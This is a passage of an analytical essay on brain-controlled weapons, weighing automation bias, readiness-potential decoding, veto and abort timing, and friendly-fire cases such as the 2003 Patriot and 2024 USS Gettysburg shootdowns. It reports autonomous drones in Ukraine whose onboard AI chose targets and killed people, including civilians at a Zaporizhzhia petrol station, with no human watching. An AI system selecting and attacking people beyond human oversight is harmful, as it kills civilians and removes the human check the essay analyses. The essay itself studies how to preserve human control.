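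Another option is to build limits into the AI that slow it down enough for people to keep up. Enemark discusses this proposal but doubts that armed forces would accept a handicap in combat. Enemark instead recommends using only drones that a pilot can meaningfully control without a brain interface.

### Comparing the arguments with the experiments

The experiments on deference suggest that people lose control because they lack information, while the case for neural links rests on the assumption that their hands are too slow. Holbrook and colleagues let participants study the final picture for as long as they liked, and most still gave way when the robot disagreed. A faster way to send their answer would not have given them the information they lacked.

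Current systems are also slow. In the long robot-arm task, the paralysed man needed about 49 seconds for each pick or placement, and the others needed about 17. Implants are much quicker, as the click experiments showed, but they save only a fraction of a second over using a hand. A pilot who has already recognised an airliner could use that time to send a "stop", but it would not help one who is still working through the list.

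Enemark's claim that operators may follow the AI has better support, although the evidence comes from people with no brain link. None of these experiments compares the same decisions made by hand and by brain signal, so it is unknown whether a BCI would make operators more likely to do so. The West Point results give some reason to think that people can learn to be more discriminating.

The stronger claim, that pilots would no longer distinguish the AI's conclusions from their own, is speculative. It requires an interface that can write detailed information into the brain, and the left-or-right prompt that DARPA tested carries far less information than a list of targets. People who share control with a robot today also tend to notice when it takes over, and dislike it. That could change if engineers make the takeover smoother.

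On this evidence, Enemark has the better argument about judgement, while supporters of neural links have a valid but narrow point about speed. Neither side emphasises the measure most likely to help, which is designing software that encourages people to question the AI's output and verify it independently. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, such designs are the most effective against automation bias. For a pilot, the software might show the drone's raw picture before its label. This checking takes time, which armed forces hope a neural link would save.

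### Drones with no human at the moment of attack

Supporters of neural links often present full autonomy as the alternative, and it is no longer hypothetical. *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, an opinion article by Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) in Tech Policy Press, relays press reports of two cases in Ukraine. About two years earlier, ten autonomous drones struck a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants, probably the first people killed this way. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," said the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He said that people had selected the area and AI had identified the targets in it.

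The second case was a Russian drone attack in July 2026 on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, which killed three civilians. One was a 19-year-old student, according to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), an opinion article summarising New York Times reporting. People programmed the drone to fly to the area, but Ukrainian investigators and experts who examined the wreckage concluded that AI running on a commercial Nvidia chip then chose its target.

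Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that the operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks, and that it failed to fly clear of a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. If so, a flying error may have contributed to the deaths as much as the choice of target did. Either way, humans made their last decision before launch, when they chose a type of object to target, and nobody was watching when the drone reached the civilians.

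Even a supervising pilot prone to automation bias would have been better than this, because the pilot could still have prevented some wrongful attacks. In the experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, participants rejected a good deal of bad advice and were more reluctant to change their minds when they had first identified civilians.

A brain interface would not necessarily have provided that check in Ukraine. One reason to build autonomous drones is that jamming cuts the link to the operator, and a brain interface needs that link as much as a joystick does. The argument for neural control is stronger for a pilot flying close to the drones, because the link is more likely to survive at short range. The Zaporizhzhia drone had no components for remote piloting, so no operator could have steered it away, by hand or by brain signal.

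## Whether the operator can take back a command

Even when the link to a weapon works, an operator who changes their mind may be too late to stop the weapon. People often cancel an action at the last moment, for instance when they are about to cross a road and a car appears. *Volitional Inhibition and Brain–Machine Interfaces: A Mandatory Wedding* (Mirabella, 2012) argues that brain interfaces need this ability too. With an ordinary trigger, the operator can still cancel in the short interval between deciding to fire and moving the finger. An interface that acts on a signal from before the movement shortens that interval.

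### From intention to movement

The brain starts to prepare a voluntary movement well before the body moves. In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke averaged EEG recordings of 512 hand movements and found a slow change in voltage, called the readiness potential, that began more than a second before the hand moved. According to Schultze-Kraft's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment* (2016), the early part comes from areas that help prepare movements, and about 400 milliseconds before a hand moves, the change becomes steeper and stronger on the opposite side of the brain. The final signal takes only about 15 milliseconds to travel from the brain to the hand.

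In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people when they had first felt the intention to move. On average, people reported feeling it about 200 milliseconds before the movement, but the readiness potential had begun about 550 milliseconds before the movement. Many writers concluded that the brain decides before the person does. Libet thought that people could still veto the movement in the last 100 to 200 milliseconds.

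The dispute matters for guns that would fire on a readiness potential. If people can still cancel a movement after the potential begins, such a gun would fire some shots that its operator would have held back. If the potential always led to a movement, the gun would only fire sooner than the operator would have.

### How long it takes to stop

Psychologists study cancelled actions with the stop-signal task. Participants press a key as fast as they can when an arrow appears, but in about a quarter of the trials a second signal means they should not press. A successful stop produces no key press to time, so researchers have to infer how long stopping took. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual model as a race between two processes, one leading to the key press and one to stopping it. The stop-signal reaction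 time is the estimated time from the stop signal to the end of the stopping process.

Suppose someone typically presses the key 500 milliseconds after the arrow appears, and stops half the time when the stop signal comes at 280 milliseconds. Their stop-signal reaction time is then about 220 milliseconds, close to the figure of around 200 milliseconds that Schultze-Kraft cites from earlier research.

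*Temporal cascade of frontal, motor and muscle processes underlying human action-stopping* (Jana, Hannah and colleagues, 2020) timed the steps in the brain and muscles as people stopped an action. Activity at the front of the brain rose about 120 milliseconds after the stop signal. The brain began to suppress movement in general at 140 milliseconds, and activity in the responding muscle fell at about 160 milliseconds. The stop-signal reaction time in the same experiment was about 220 milliseconds.

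Longer movements are easier to interrupt. In *Global Motor System Suppression as the Primary Mechanism of Human Action Stopping*, Ray Chaudhuri, Long and Hannah (2025) had people reach about ten centimetres towards a target. In this kind of task, people who are signalled to stop halt the arm before it reaches the target in about 96% of trials, often after it has started to move. The researchers assume that in the other 4% the stopping process never started.

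An operator would probably be slower than the participants in stop-signal experiments. Verbruggen and colleagues recommend a conspicuous stop signal, and participants know that one may come at any time. An operator who has mistaken a shovel for a rifle gets no such signal and first has to notice the mistake. The 220 milliseconds include almost no time for that.

### A duel with a computer

Schultze-Kraft and colleagues in Berlin tested whether people can stop after the readiness potential has begun. Participants sat with one foot in front of a pedal and watched a light. Once the light had been green for two seconds, they could press the pedal whenever they liked, unless the light turned red. They won a point for pressing on green and lost one for pressing on red. They wore an EEG cap, and electrodes on the calf recorded when the muscle became active. Twelve people took part, but the researchers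 dropped two whose readiness potentials were too weak for the computer to detect.

In the first stage, the light turned red at random times. The computer used recordings from this stage to learn what the EEG looked like in the 1.2 seconds before a movement. In the second stage, it checked the EEG every 10 milliseconds and turned the light red when it detected a readiness potential. Before the third stage, the researchers told the participants that the computer was predicting their movements and asked them to be unpredictable. In 40% of the trials in the last two stages, the computer recorded its prediction but left the light green, which showed how early it could have intervened.

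| What happened | Random red light | Computer predicting | Computer predicting, participants told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed before the light turned red | 66.5% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Pressed after it turned red | 1.2% | 19.5% | 22.8% |
| Calf muscle became active, but no press | 2.2% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| No movement after it turned red | 30.1% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

Whether people could still stop depended on when the red light came on. They hardly ever moved if it came on more than 200 milliseconds before the muscle would have become active. If it came on later, they could no longer avoid starting the movement, but they could often avoid finishing it. The foot took 316 milliseconds on average to get from the first muscle activity to the press, so there was a second, shorter chance to stop. Once the movement was well under way, people usually completed the press.

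Schultze-Kraft calls the 200-millisecond mark the point of no return. It matches the stop-signal reaction time, and the signal from brain to calf takes only 25 to 30 milliseconds. People therefore seem to lose the ability to stop because stopping takes time, not because the readiness potential commits them to moving.

The evidence is weakest for the third of trials in which nobody moved after the red light. Some participants may have cancelled a movement, but in other trials the computer may have reacted to a random fluctuation. The researchers looked for a separate sign of preparation, the weakening of certain brain rhythms before a movement. A classifier found it with 58.9% accuracy in these trials, compared with 50.5% when the red light was random and 50% by chance. This suggests that at least some were real cancellations, but it doesn't give a reliable count. If the computer had fired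 a gun instead of changing a light, all of these trials would have ended in a shot. Some of the shots would have come before a person could reconsider, and others when nobody was preparing to move.

Tests on ten people in one laboratory are a small basis for an exact limit. *Probing for Intentions* cites Matsuhashi and Hallett's earlier estimate of about 130 milliseconds for the point of no return. They used sounds at random times instead of a light triggered by brain activity. People generally react faster to sounds, which may explain part of the difference. The limit also varies from one movement to the next. In their review *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues (2016), including Schultze-Kraft, warn that it may be impossible to tell whether someone has passed it in a particular case.

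Knowing about the computer did not help the participants either. Their readiness potentials looked the same when they were trying to be unpredictable, and later work also suggests that people cannot control this signal. An operator therefore probably could not learn to hide early preparation from a decoder that acted on it.

### What the readiness potential means

Some neuroscientists doubt that the early part of the readiness potential reflects a decision. Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed in 2012 that brain activity drifts up and down at random and that a spontaneous movement starts when it crosses a threshold. Researchers average only the recordings that end in a movement and align them at the moment it starts, so the average looks like a steady build-up. In this view, the brain commits to moving only about 200 milliseconds before the movement. A decoder that acted much earlier would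 often respond to a fluctuation that was about to subside.

The duel experiment cannot show when the decision occurs. Schultze-Kraft accepts that it might come one second or 200 milliseconds before the movement, but the results are evidence against the view that people are irreversibly committed to moving once the readiness potential begins.

It is also unclear how far any of this applies to a decision to kill. The review *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites experiments in which the readiness potential appeared before arbitrary choices but not before more deliberate ones, but *To jump or not to jump* reports similar readiness potentials before 192-metre bungee jumps and one-metre jumps. These findings may be compatible, because a bungee jumper has usually already decided to jump and only has to choose the moment. A soldier who has judged a target lawful and is waiting to fire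 is in a similar position. A decoder might detect the preparation to fire without showing anything about the earlier judgement.

### Braking before the foot moves

The clearest case for acting on early signals comes from driving. In a 2011 study that Blankertz and colleagues summarise, Stefan Haufe and colleagues had 18 people in a simulator follow 20 metres behind another car at 100 kilometres an hour. The car in front occasionally braked sharply, and the participants had to brake at once. The researchers recorded EEG, muscle activity in the right leg and pedal movement.

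They estimated that a detector using these signals could save around 130 milliseconds. *Emergency Braking Evoked Brain Activities during Distracted Driving* confirms that this saving is relative to a system that used the pedals alone. At that speed, it would shorten the braking distance by 3.66 metres, which could prevent a crash. The team later found similar signals in 20 people driving a real car on a test track.

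The detector used leg muscle activity as well as EEG. Leg muscles become active when the movement is already starting, so part of the gain may have come from them. Besides preparation to brake, the EEG included a response to the flashing brake light and a P300 (the wave that reactive BCIs use), which reflected the importance of the flash. A driver who saw the same light and decided to swerve would presumably produce the same response and P300.

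Each millisecond by which the system acts sooner leaves the operator one millisecond less to change their mind. Suppose a driver needs 200 milliseconds to stop a movement. With an ordinary pedal, the driver can still avoid braking if they notice a better way out at least 200 milliseconds before the pedal goes down. If the car brakes 130 milliseconds earlier, they have to notice it at least 330 milliseconds before the pedal goes down.

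Earlier detection leaves the operator less time to take back a command. Nguyen and Chung (2019), in *Detection of Driver Braking Intention Using EEG Signals During Simulated Driving*, detected the intention to brake about 600 milliseconds before their ten participants braked, with 91% accuracy. A car that acted on this signal would take away more than half a second in which the driver could have changed their mind.

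This may be a good trade-off for a car, where unnecessary braking is usually less harmful than a collision, but it is a much worse one for a gun. Blankertz and colleagues conclude that "no critical actions should be triggered in this way" because the user loses the chance to reassess the situation. They mention using the early signal to tighten the seat belts, which does no harm if the driver then decides not to brake. A weapon could similarly use the signal only to point a camera or ready a sensor.

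### A finger, an active BCI and a reactive BCI

The same reasoning makes it possible to compare different triggers. If c is the time at which the command reaches the weapon and s is the time the operator needs to stop, the latest useful warning comes at

w = c − s

Suppose a target appears on the screen at time zero. The operator begins to squeeze a trigger after 600 milliseconds, and the weapon receives the command 100 milliseconds later. Both figures are invented for the example, and a careful decision would take far longer. The stopping time is 220 milliseconds, as in the experiment by Jana and colleagues.

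| Control | Command reaches the weapon | Latest useful warning |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger finger | 700 ms | 480 ms |
| Active BCI that takes 680 ms to decode an attempted movement | 1,280 ms | At best 1,060 ms |
| Active BCI that acts 200 ms before the movement would start | 400 ms | 180 ms |
| Reactive BCI | About 500 ms | None, because there is no movement to withhold |

The slow active BCI uses the delay of the click decoder described earlier, at its more sensitive setting. It appears to give the operator more time to cancel than a finger press does, but only if abandoning the attempt also cancels the command. That decoder needed four "grasp" labels out of seven, so a user who gave up early might have kept it from reaching four. Nobody has tested this, and the user normally clicked with a brief attempt, so the last chance to cancel could come much earlier. Designers could make cancelling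 easier by requiring the operator to keep up the mental command until the weapon fires. This would preserve a veto but sacrifice the speed that makes the interface attractive.

By contrast, the fast active BCI is 300 milliseconds faster than a finger press, but the operator can take back a command only if a warning appears within 180 milliseconds of the target. The operator would have to see the reason not to fire almost as soon as the target itself.

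With a reactive BCI, the operator has no movement to hold back. The stopping process that Jana and colleagues measured suppresses muscles, whereas a P300 is the brain's response to a picture. The operator could press a separate "stop" button, but that is a new action, which they would have to complete before the decoder finished. Koecke also concludes that a reactive operator cannot veto an attack, and considers such weapons unlawful for that reason.

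### Does the signal come before awareness?

Koecke's argument depends partly on the claim that the brain responds before the operator is aware of the target. That claim is doubtful for the P300. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others have linked this wave to the moment when information becomes conscious. Other researchers place awareness earlier, at around 200 milliseconds, and think the P300 reflects later processing, such as preparing to report what one has seen. On either view, the operator would be aware of the target by the time the wave peaks. However, some experiments have found similar waves for stimuli that people did not report noticing, so the question remains open.

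Koecke's conclusion about the veto does not depend on the claim. Suppose the operator becomes aware of the target at 300 milliseconds and the command goes out at 500. That leaves 200 milliseconds, slightly less than people need to stop a simple key press, even with a clear signal and no judgement to make. The operator can also be aware of a figure with a rifle without having decided that the figure is a lawful target. An operator could therefore be fully conscious throughout and still have no control over the shot, which is another reason to use a reactive BCI only to select images for closer inspection.

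### The brain's response to a mistake

EEG can detect a brain response called an error-related potential within a few hundred milliseconds of a person making a mistake or seeing a machine make one. In principle, a weapon could use this response as a signal to stop.

Pfister (2025), in *Error‐Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto‐Cancellation of Action Slips*, suggests that when people make a mistake themselves, the error signal may come from immediate efforts to cancel the movement. The paper cites experiments in which the signal's timing closely followed the moment when the mistaken movement slowed most sharply. If so, the signal could be useful with a fast brain-controlled trigger. An operator's brain might already be trying to cancel a movement after the decoder had sent the command, and the system could use the error signal to cancel the command too.

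Researchers have also used error-related potentials to correct robots. In 2017 a team led by Andres Salazar-Gomez had people watch a robot choose between two options, and used their EEG responses to correct it in real time. When the system misread a response, people produced a second one as they saw the robot get it wrong. Including this second response greatly improved the classification. In other experiments, a machine learns from these signals over many attempts. Gielas describes these methods as at an early stage, but suggests that they could help keep military systems in line with human intentions.

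Error-related potentials occur only after a person sees a mistake, so they come too late if a gun has already fired at the wrong person. A missile that flies for 20 seconds could still be diverted after a one-second delay. The signal is therefore better suited to aborting an attack under way than to vetoing one before it starts. Even then, a spoken order or a button would be almost as fast and much easier to interpret, so the brain signal would be most useful as an extra alarm when the operator is busy.

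The brain's error response could support a veto only if the weapon displayed its chosen action before carrying it out. The software might outline a target, wait a second, and hold fire if the operator's brain responded as if to an error. But if the weapon fired whenever it detected no objection, a missed signal would count as consent. A decoder that missed one error response in five would let through one in five of the mistakes the operator noticed. It would also miss any the operator did not notice, such as when the operator believed a wrong label from the targeting software.

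## Whether colleagues can intervene before the action completes

If the operator cannot take back a command, a colleague may still be able to stop the attack, depending mostly on the weapon. Nobody can recall a bullet, but a guided missile may take half a minute to arrive, and its crew can steer it away in that time. Either way, the colleague has to know that an attack is coming, and a silent neural command makes that harder.

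### What colleagues see and hear now

Peter Lee, a British academic and former Royal Air Force chaplain, sat beside a Reaper crew during an attack on one of two Islamic State fighters. In Fighter Sweep's *30 seconds to live* (2018), he recalls that the pilot received the attack briefing and legal approval, then said "rifle" as the missile left the aircraft. Lee knew then that the man on the screen had about 30 seconds to live. Although he was only a visitor, he could follow each stage because the crew spoke it aloud.

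A brain signal in place of the trigger would remove some of these cues and leave others alone.

| How colleagues follow or stop an attack now | If a brain signal gives the command to fire |
|---|---|
| Spoken clearance and attack briefing | Remain, if the rules still require them |
| The pilot's hand on the trigger | Disappears |
| The call of "rifle" at launch | Disappears, unless the pilot still says it or the system announces it |
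| Shared video | Remains, but shows the target and not what the operator intends |
| Another person's consent to release the weapon | Remains, if the weapon or the rules still require it |
| Steering the missile away | Remains, because it depends on the missile's guidance |

The interface removes only the hand movement and perhaps the launch call. Armed forces would have to choose to drop the other steps, but the desire for speed that leads them to buy the interface is also a reason to do so. Gielas lists shouting a warning among the slow physical steps that a brain-computer interface could bypass, but that shout may be a colleague's only notice of what is about to happen.

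Even with all these cues, colleagues may not stop a mistaken attack. In 2011 a Predator drone killed two Americans in Afghanistan during an ambush on a platoon of Marines. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*, the pilot at first told the crew to wait because the figures on the screen "could be animals in the field". Seconds later he saw muzzle flashes and became sure the figures were the enemy. The Press Herald reports that the mission involved people at four locations, and that some who saw the flashes noticed the figures were firing away from the Marines under attack. The Marines' command post still authorised the strike, 29 minutes after the ambush began.

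Colleagues also find it easier to pass on a message that the crew expects. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reconstructs the conversation of another Predator crew as it followed vehicles in Afghanistan. Analysts watching the video typed that one man might have a weapon, and the pilot immediately told the other forces involved. Two minutes later the analysts typed that at least one child was near a vehicle, and the crew took this much less well. The analysts had noticed the child, decided it mattered and signalled in time, but they had no power to stop anything themselves.

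### How much time a colleague needs

A colleague can stop an attack after the moment of command only if

n + d + s + a < T

Here n is the time to notice that something is wrong, d the time to decide to intervene, s the time to signal, a the time the abort needs to work, and T the time from the command to the weapon's effect. Timing starts at the command, so n includes any time before there is something to notice. For a veto, the available time instead runs from the first sign that the operator is about to fire until the command goes to the weapon.

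Stop-signal experiments are a poor guide to n, d and s, because participants are told what to look for. A recent accident at sea is a better guide. The Royal Navy's *Naval aviator recognised for cat-like reactions to save 2.5m drone helicopter* (2026) describes how a 200-kilogram Peregrine drone had a computer error and began to fall towards the water. Lieutenant Commander Hill noticed it "almost out of the corner of my eye", pressed three buttons in the right order to take manual control, and ordered a full climb. The drone recovered one or two feet above the sea.

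The rescue took a few seconds, which is close to the best that can be expected. The operators were already in position to land the drone by hand, the fault was obvious, and it was clear that the drone should not crash. A colleague who sees a weapon fire has to work out whether the attack is a mistake. Three seconds is therefore an optimistic estimate of the time needed to notice, decide and signal.

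The table applies the condition to four weapons. The missile's flight time comes from Lee's account. The three-second allowance for its satellite link is based on Enemark, who puts the delay at a few seconds. The bullet travels at 900 metres a second towards a target 100 metres away, as in the earlier suit example. The other figures are illustrative assumptions. The suit takes half a second to raise a rifle, the loitering drone dives at 40 metres a second, and both the drone and the missile need five seconds to turn far enough away.

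| Weapon | From command to effect | Left for noticing, deciding and signalling |
|---|---|---|
| Gun on a ground robot | 0.1 s | None |
| Powered suit that raises a rifle and fires | 0.6 s | Less than 0.5 s |
| Loitering drone, 200 m from its target | 5 s | None |
| Loitering drone, 1,000 m from its target | 25 s | 20 s |
| Hellfire missile from a Reaper | 30 s | 22 s |

With the gun, a colleague has only a veto. The colleague could cut a burst short, but at ten rounds a second, the gun would fire 30 rounds if they took three seconds to intervene.

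The suit gives slightly more warning because the rifle has to be raised before it can fire. Half a second is longer than the 220 milliseconds people need to stop a simple movement of their own, so an observer already holding a remote lock might just intervene in time if they treated every raised rifle as a signal to stop, but would be too late if they first had to judge whether the rifle was pointing at the wrong person.

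Whether colleagues can stop a loitering drone's attack depends on where the drone is when the command arrives. It can circle for a long time beforehand, which gives them plenty of time to veto the attack. Designers could also give them longer to abort by starting the drone's dive from further away, although that would give the target more time to escape.

An alert colleague has enough time to intervene while the missile is in flight, but several people may have to share the 22 seconds available. If a controller on the ground spots a child, the controller has to tell the sensor operator, who has to understand the warning before moving the laser. A pilot flying near the drone would avoid the satellite delay and gain about three seconds. If the missile were fired from closer and took only ten seconds to arrive, the same crew would have two seconds instead of 22.

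### Lost time and lost warning

The fast brain-controlled trigger in the earlier comparison saved 300 milliseconds over a finger. This matters to the operator, whose own point of no return falls within a few hundred milliseconds of the movement, but it makes almost no difference to a colleague. The missile still takes 30 seconds to arrive, so the colleague has just as long to abort. The time for a veto shrinks by 0.3 seconds, but a person who needs three seconds could not have used that time anyway.

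Colleagues lose far more time without the warning than the operator gains. If everyone hears "rifle" at launch, they have the full 22 seconds to intervene. If the launch is silent and a colleague realises only ten seconds later, from a change on the screen, that a missile is in the air, 12 seconds remain. The ten seconds lost are more than 30 times what the operator gained. With a gun, the clearance and the checklist may be the only warning a colleague gets, and without them there is no time to intervene.

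Losing the procedure would be even worse, because it gives other people minutes or hours to object. The 2021 American drone strike in Kabul that killed the aid worker Zemerai Ahmadi and other civilians shows how much the timing of information matters. SOFREP's *The CIA Warned the Military Seconds After the US Missile That Killed ...* relays a CNN report, based on three anonymous sources, that the CIA warned the military seconds after the launch that civilians, including children, were in the compound. By then, as many as six Reaper drones had reportedly followed Ahmadi for eight hours.

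If the report is right, colleagues had eight hours to veto the strike but only seconds to abort it, and in those seconds the warning had to get from one organisation to another. Requiring the crew to have the CIA's assessment before firing would have helped much more than a slower trigger.

A neural command is dangerous mainly because it is silent and because armed forces may be tempted to remove the conversations around it, and less because it is fast. Armed forces could therefore keep most of the protection that colleagues provide by replacing the lost cues and keeping the approvals. That protection may be limited, since people who have both the time and the power to stop an attack often don't.

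### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, units using the American Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Enemark blames excessive trust in the machine. The investigations show that trust contributed, but that the crews also lacked the information and training to doubt what they saw.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot missile system for decades, describes its controls in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it. In both modes, the operator can also abort the missile in flight. Despite these controls, the automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing, and operators had few points at which they could influence what the software was doing.

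The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as a radar-homing missile. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. If they had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

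The crew had reason not to wait, because they thought the missile was coming straight at them. The Tornado did not answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had lost power without warning the pilots. The battery could not try a second type of query, which all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained and destroyed the aircraft at a range of 25 kilometres. The colleagues who might have recognised the Tornado were elsewhere and could not see what the crew saw.

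After this, commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Interference between radars then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare to fire. Because the software was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to the F-18.

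An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley considers this unfair and thinks the board judged with hindsight. As far as the crew knew, they were shooting at a ballistic missile, and Hawley doubts they were ever certain they had engaged an aircraft. In the timing condition, n was longer than the missile's flight, so it didn't matter how quickly anyone could have pressed a button.

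The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, or 18%, were friendly fire. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. The Patriot mistakenly shot down only about one coalition flight in 20,000, but there were so few real targets that these mistakes still made up a large share of its engagements. A brain-controlled weapon in crowded airspace would face the same problem as the reactive BCIs discussed earlier.

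The board also found that the Army had trained the operators to trust the software, which made sense during a heavy missile attack but not when many friendly aircraft were flying. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley is less hopeful about this than the board. A general described the work to him as nearly 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Hawley concludes that people are very bad at supervising a machine that seldom requires intervention, and he considers a system with a badly trained crew to be in effect fully automated.

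The Army has since added another check to the chain of command and taught trainees to question the computer's identification, but Hawley says it did not lengthen training much. This is discouraging for any plan that relies on a colleague to watch a neural operator, because the colleague would have even less to do than a Patriot crew and would have to stay alert for a mistake that might come once a year.

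### "Stop shooting at us"

In a more recent case, colleagues did raise the alarm. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and fired at another. Its crew had mistaken the jets for cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships there. The two airmen in the downed jet ejected and survived.

Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) sets out the Navy's timeline. The cruiser fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. At 11:25 a military lawyer with the carrier group noticed friendly markings on a track that others had labelled an enemy missile. Somebody then said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the group's watch did not order a hold or ceasefire for almost five minutes.

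That was several minutes too late for both jets. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that calls to cease fire were ignored or went unheard. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes, which presumably means the captain's subordinates did not challenge the decision firmly enough. Everyone involved could speak and be heard normally, so a system that only restored those cues to a neural weapon might fail just as badly.

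It is unclear whether anyone aborted the second missile. The crew of the second jet saw the missile's motor burn out before it passed one or two plane lengths behind them. Fox News reported soon afterwards that the Navy was looking into whether the cruiser had switched off the missile's guidance. The Washington Times (2025) writes that the missile "deactivated before impact", but does not say whether a person deactivated it. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

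In some clearer cases, a colleague has stopped an attack, though not one with modern weapons. At My Lai in Vietnam, on 16 March 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson saw US soldiers killing civilians. He landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers, told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked, and had the villagers flown to safety. His reports also helped bring about the order to stop the killing. Thompson could see for himself what was happening, could intervene without the soldiers' cooperation, and had plenty of time because the massacre went on for hours. A colleague watching a neural operator's video feed might have none of these advantages.

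### Asking a second person to consent

One remedy is to make the weapon wait until a second person agrees. This would be very effective against false activations. The click decoder described earlier produced a median of 1.74 false clicks an hour at its strictest setting, or one every 34 minutes. Suppose that two operators each use such a decoder, and that the weapon fires only if the second person's click follows the first person's within ten seconds. If the errors are independent, the rate of false double commands is

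1.74 × (1.74 × 10 / 3,600) ≈ 0.0084 an hour

or about one in 119 hours. An explosion that startled both operators could cause both errors at once, so the real figure would be worse. It would be simpler and safer for the second person to press a button.

Consent protects much less against a mistake that both people share. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes commanding a platoon of US Army Rangers in a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Several people had agreed, but they were all looking at the same confusing scene with the same expectation.

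If an operator wrongly wants to attack in 10% of cases, and the second person independently makes the same mistake in 10% of those, 1% of cases end in a wrongful attack. If the second person goes along with half of the operator's mistakes, 5% do. To judge independently, the second person needs a separate source of information, such as another camera angle or a list of friendly aircraft, and should ideally reach a judgement before learning the operator's.

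Requiring a second person's approval delays each attack by a few seconds, takes another trained person, and leaves the weapon unable to fire if that person is dead, distracted or out of contact. After the F-18 shootdown, the US Air Force applied a strict version of this requirement by allowing Patriot units to fire only with its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to be practical, and that the rule in effect took the Patriot out of the war. The rule happened to do no harm because Iraq fired no more missiles that the Patriot needed to stop.

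### A manual arming switch

The manual switch suggested earlier limits false activations, and colleagues can see it. Using it would delay the operator by about a second and occupy one hand, unless a colleague holds the switch.

The standby setting on the Patriot launchers was a switch of this kind, and the F-18 case shows how one can go wrong. The officer thought that "ready" meant "able to fire", but that setting made the software fire at whatever it was already tracking. A neural weapon could repeat this error if it stored a command decoded while the weapon was still on safe, then carried it out when armed. Arming should therefore erase any earlier command, so that the operator has to give a new one. Crews also need to practise with the switch until everyone who might order its use knows exactly what it does.

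### A delay that colleagues can see

The weapon could also announce the decoded command and wait before acting on it. A screen and a recorded voice might tell everyone which target the operator has selected and count down from three. This would give colleagues back the warning they lose when commands are silent. With a gun, the countdown would be their only chance to intervene after the operator has decided.

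The shortest useful delay is about three seconds, ten times the time saved by the neural command. The legal scholar Gregor Noll has argued more generally that human review would cancel the gain in speed, and these figures support his argument. The interface would still leave both of the operator's hands free, which may be reason enough to use it in some jobs.

The risk of a delay depends on the target. A vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 42 metres in three seconds, so the weapon has to keep tracking it and should restart the countdown if the situation changes. Three seconds hardly matter when the target is a building, but waiting that long to fire at an incoming missile could get the crew killed. A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, but if the battery's computer had been right, waiting might have killed the operators. Some forces would want a button to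 skip the countdown in self-defence, and a frightened crew would be likely to use it in just the situations where mistakes happen.

A pilot who says "rifle" tells colleagues what the pilot means to do, whereas a display would show what the decoder has inferred. If the decoder were wrong, the screen would show an attack that nobody wanted, and colleagues might assume that the operator had chosen it. The operator would have to watch the same display and be able to cancel the attack. Better still, the operator could say the target aloud, and colleagues could object if it did not match the screen.

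Colleagues would also need the authority to stop the countdown themselves. The analysts who typed their warning about a child had to persuade a crew that did not want to hear it. With a stop button that works without the operator's agreement, colleagues could pause the attack before any such argument.

### Passing the decision to someone else

Gielas suggests using passive BCIs to detect when a soldier is mentally overloaded and pass the decision to another under less stress. This might prevent some bad decisions that colleagues would otherwise have to stop. Overloaded operators are also less likely to notice their own overload, so an outside measurement could be useful.

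The new person, however, needs time to understand the situation before deciding anything. On the Gettysburg, according to TWZ, the people on duty at the time of the shootdown did not know that the system for identifying friendly aircraft was not working. Knowing this would have given them reason to doubt their screens. A soldier who takes over a decision mid-engagement could easily miss something similar, and might appear calm to the sensors because of it.

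A transfer is therefore most useful early in an engagement, when there is still time for a briefing. When only seconds remain, it would be safer for the system to hold fire than to give the decision to someone who has only just seen the target. Either way, the system must make clear to both people who is in charge, because otherwise each may assume the other is watching.

### Pooling several people's brain signals

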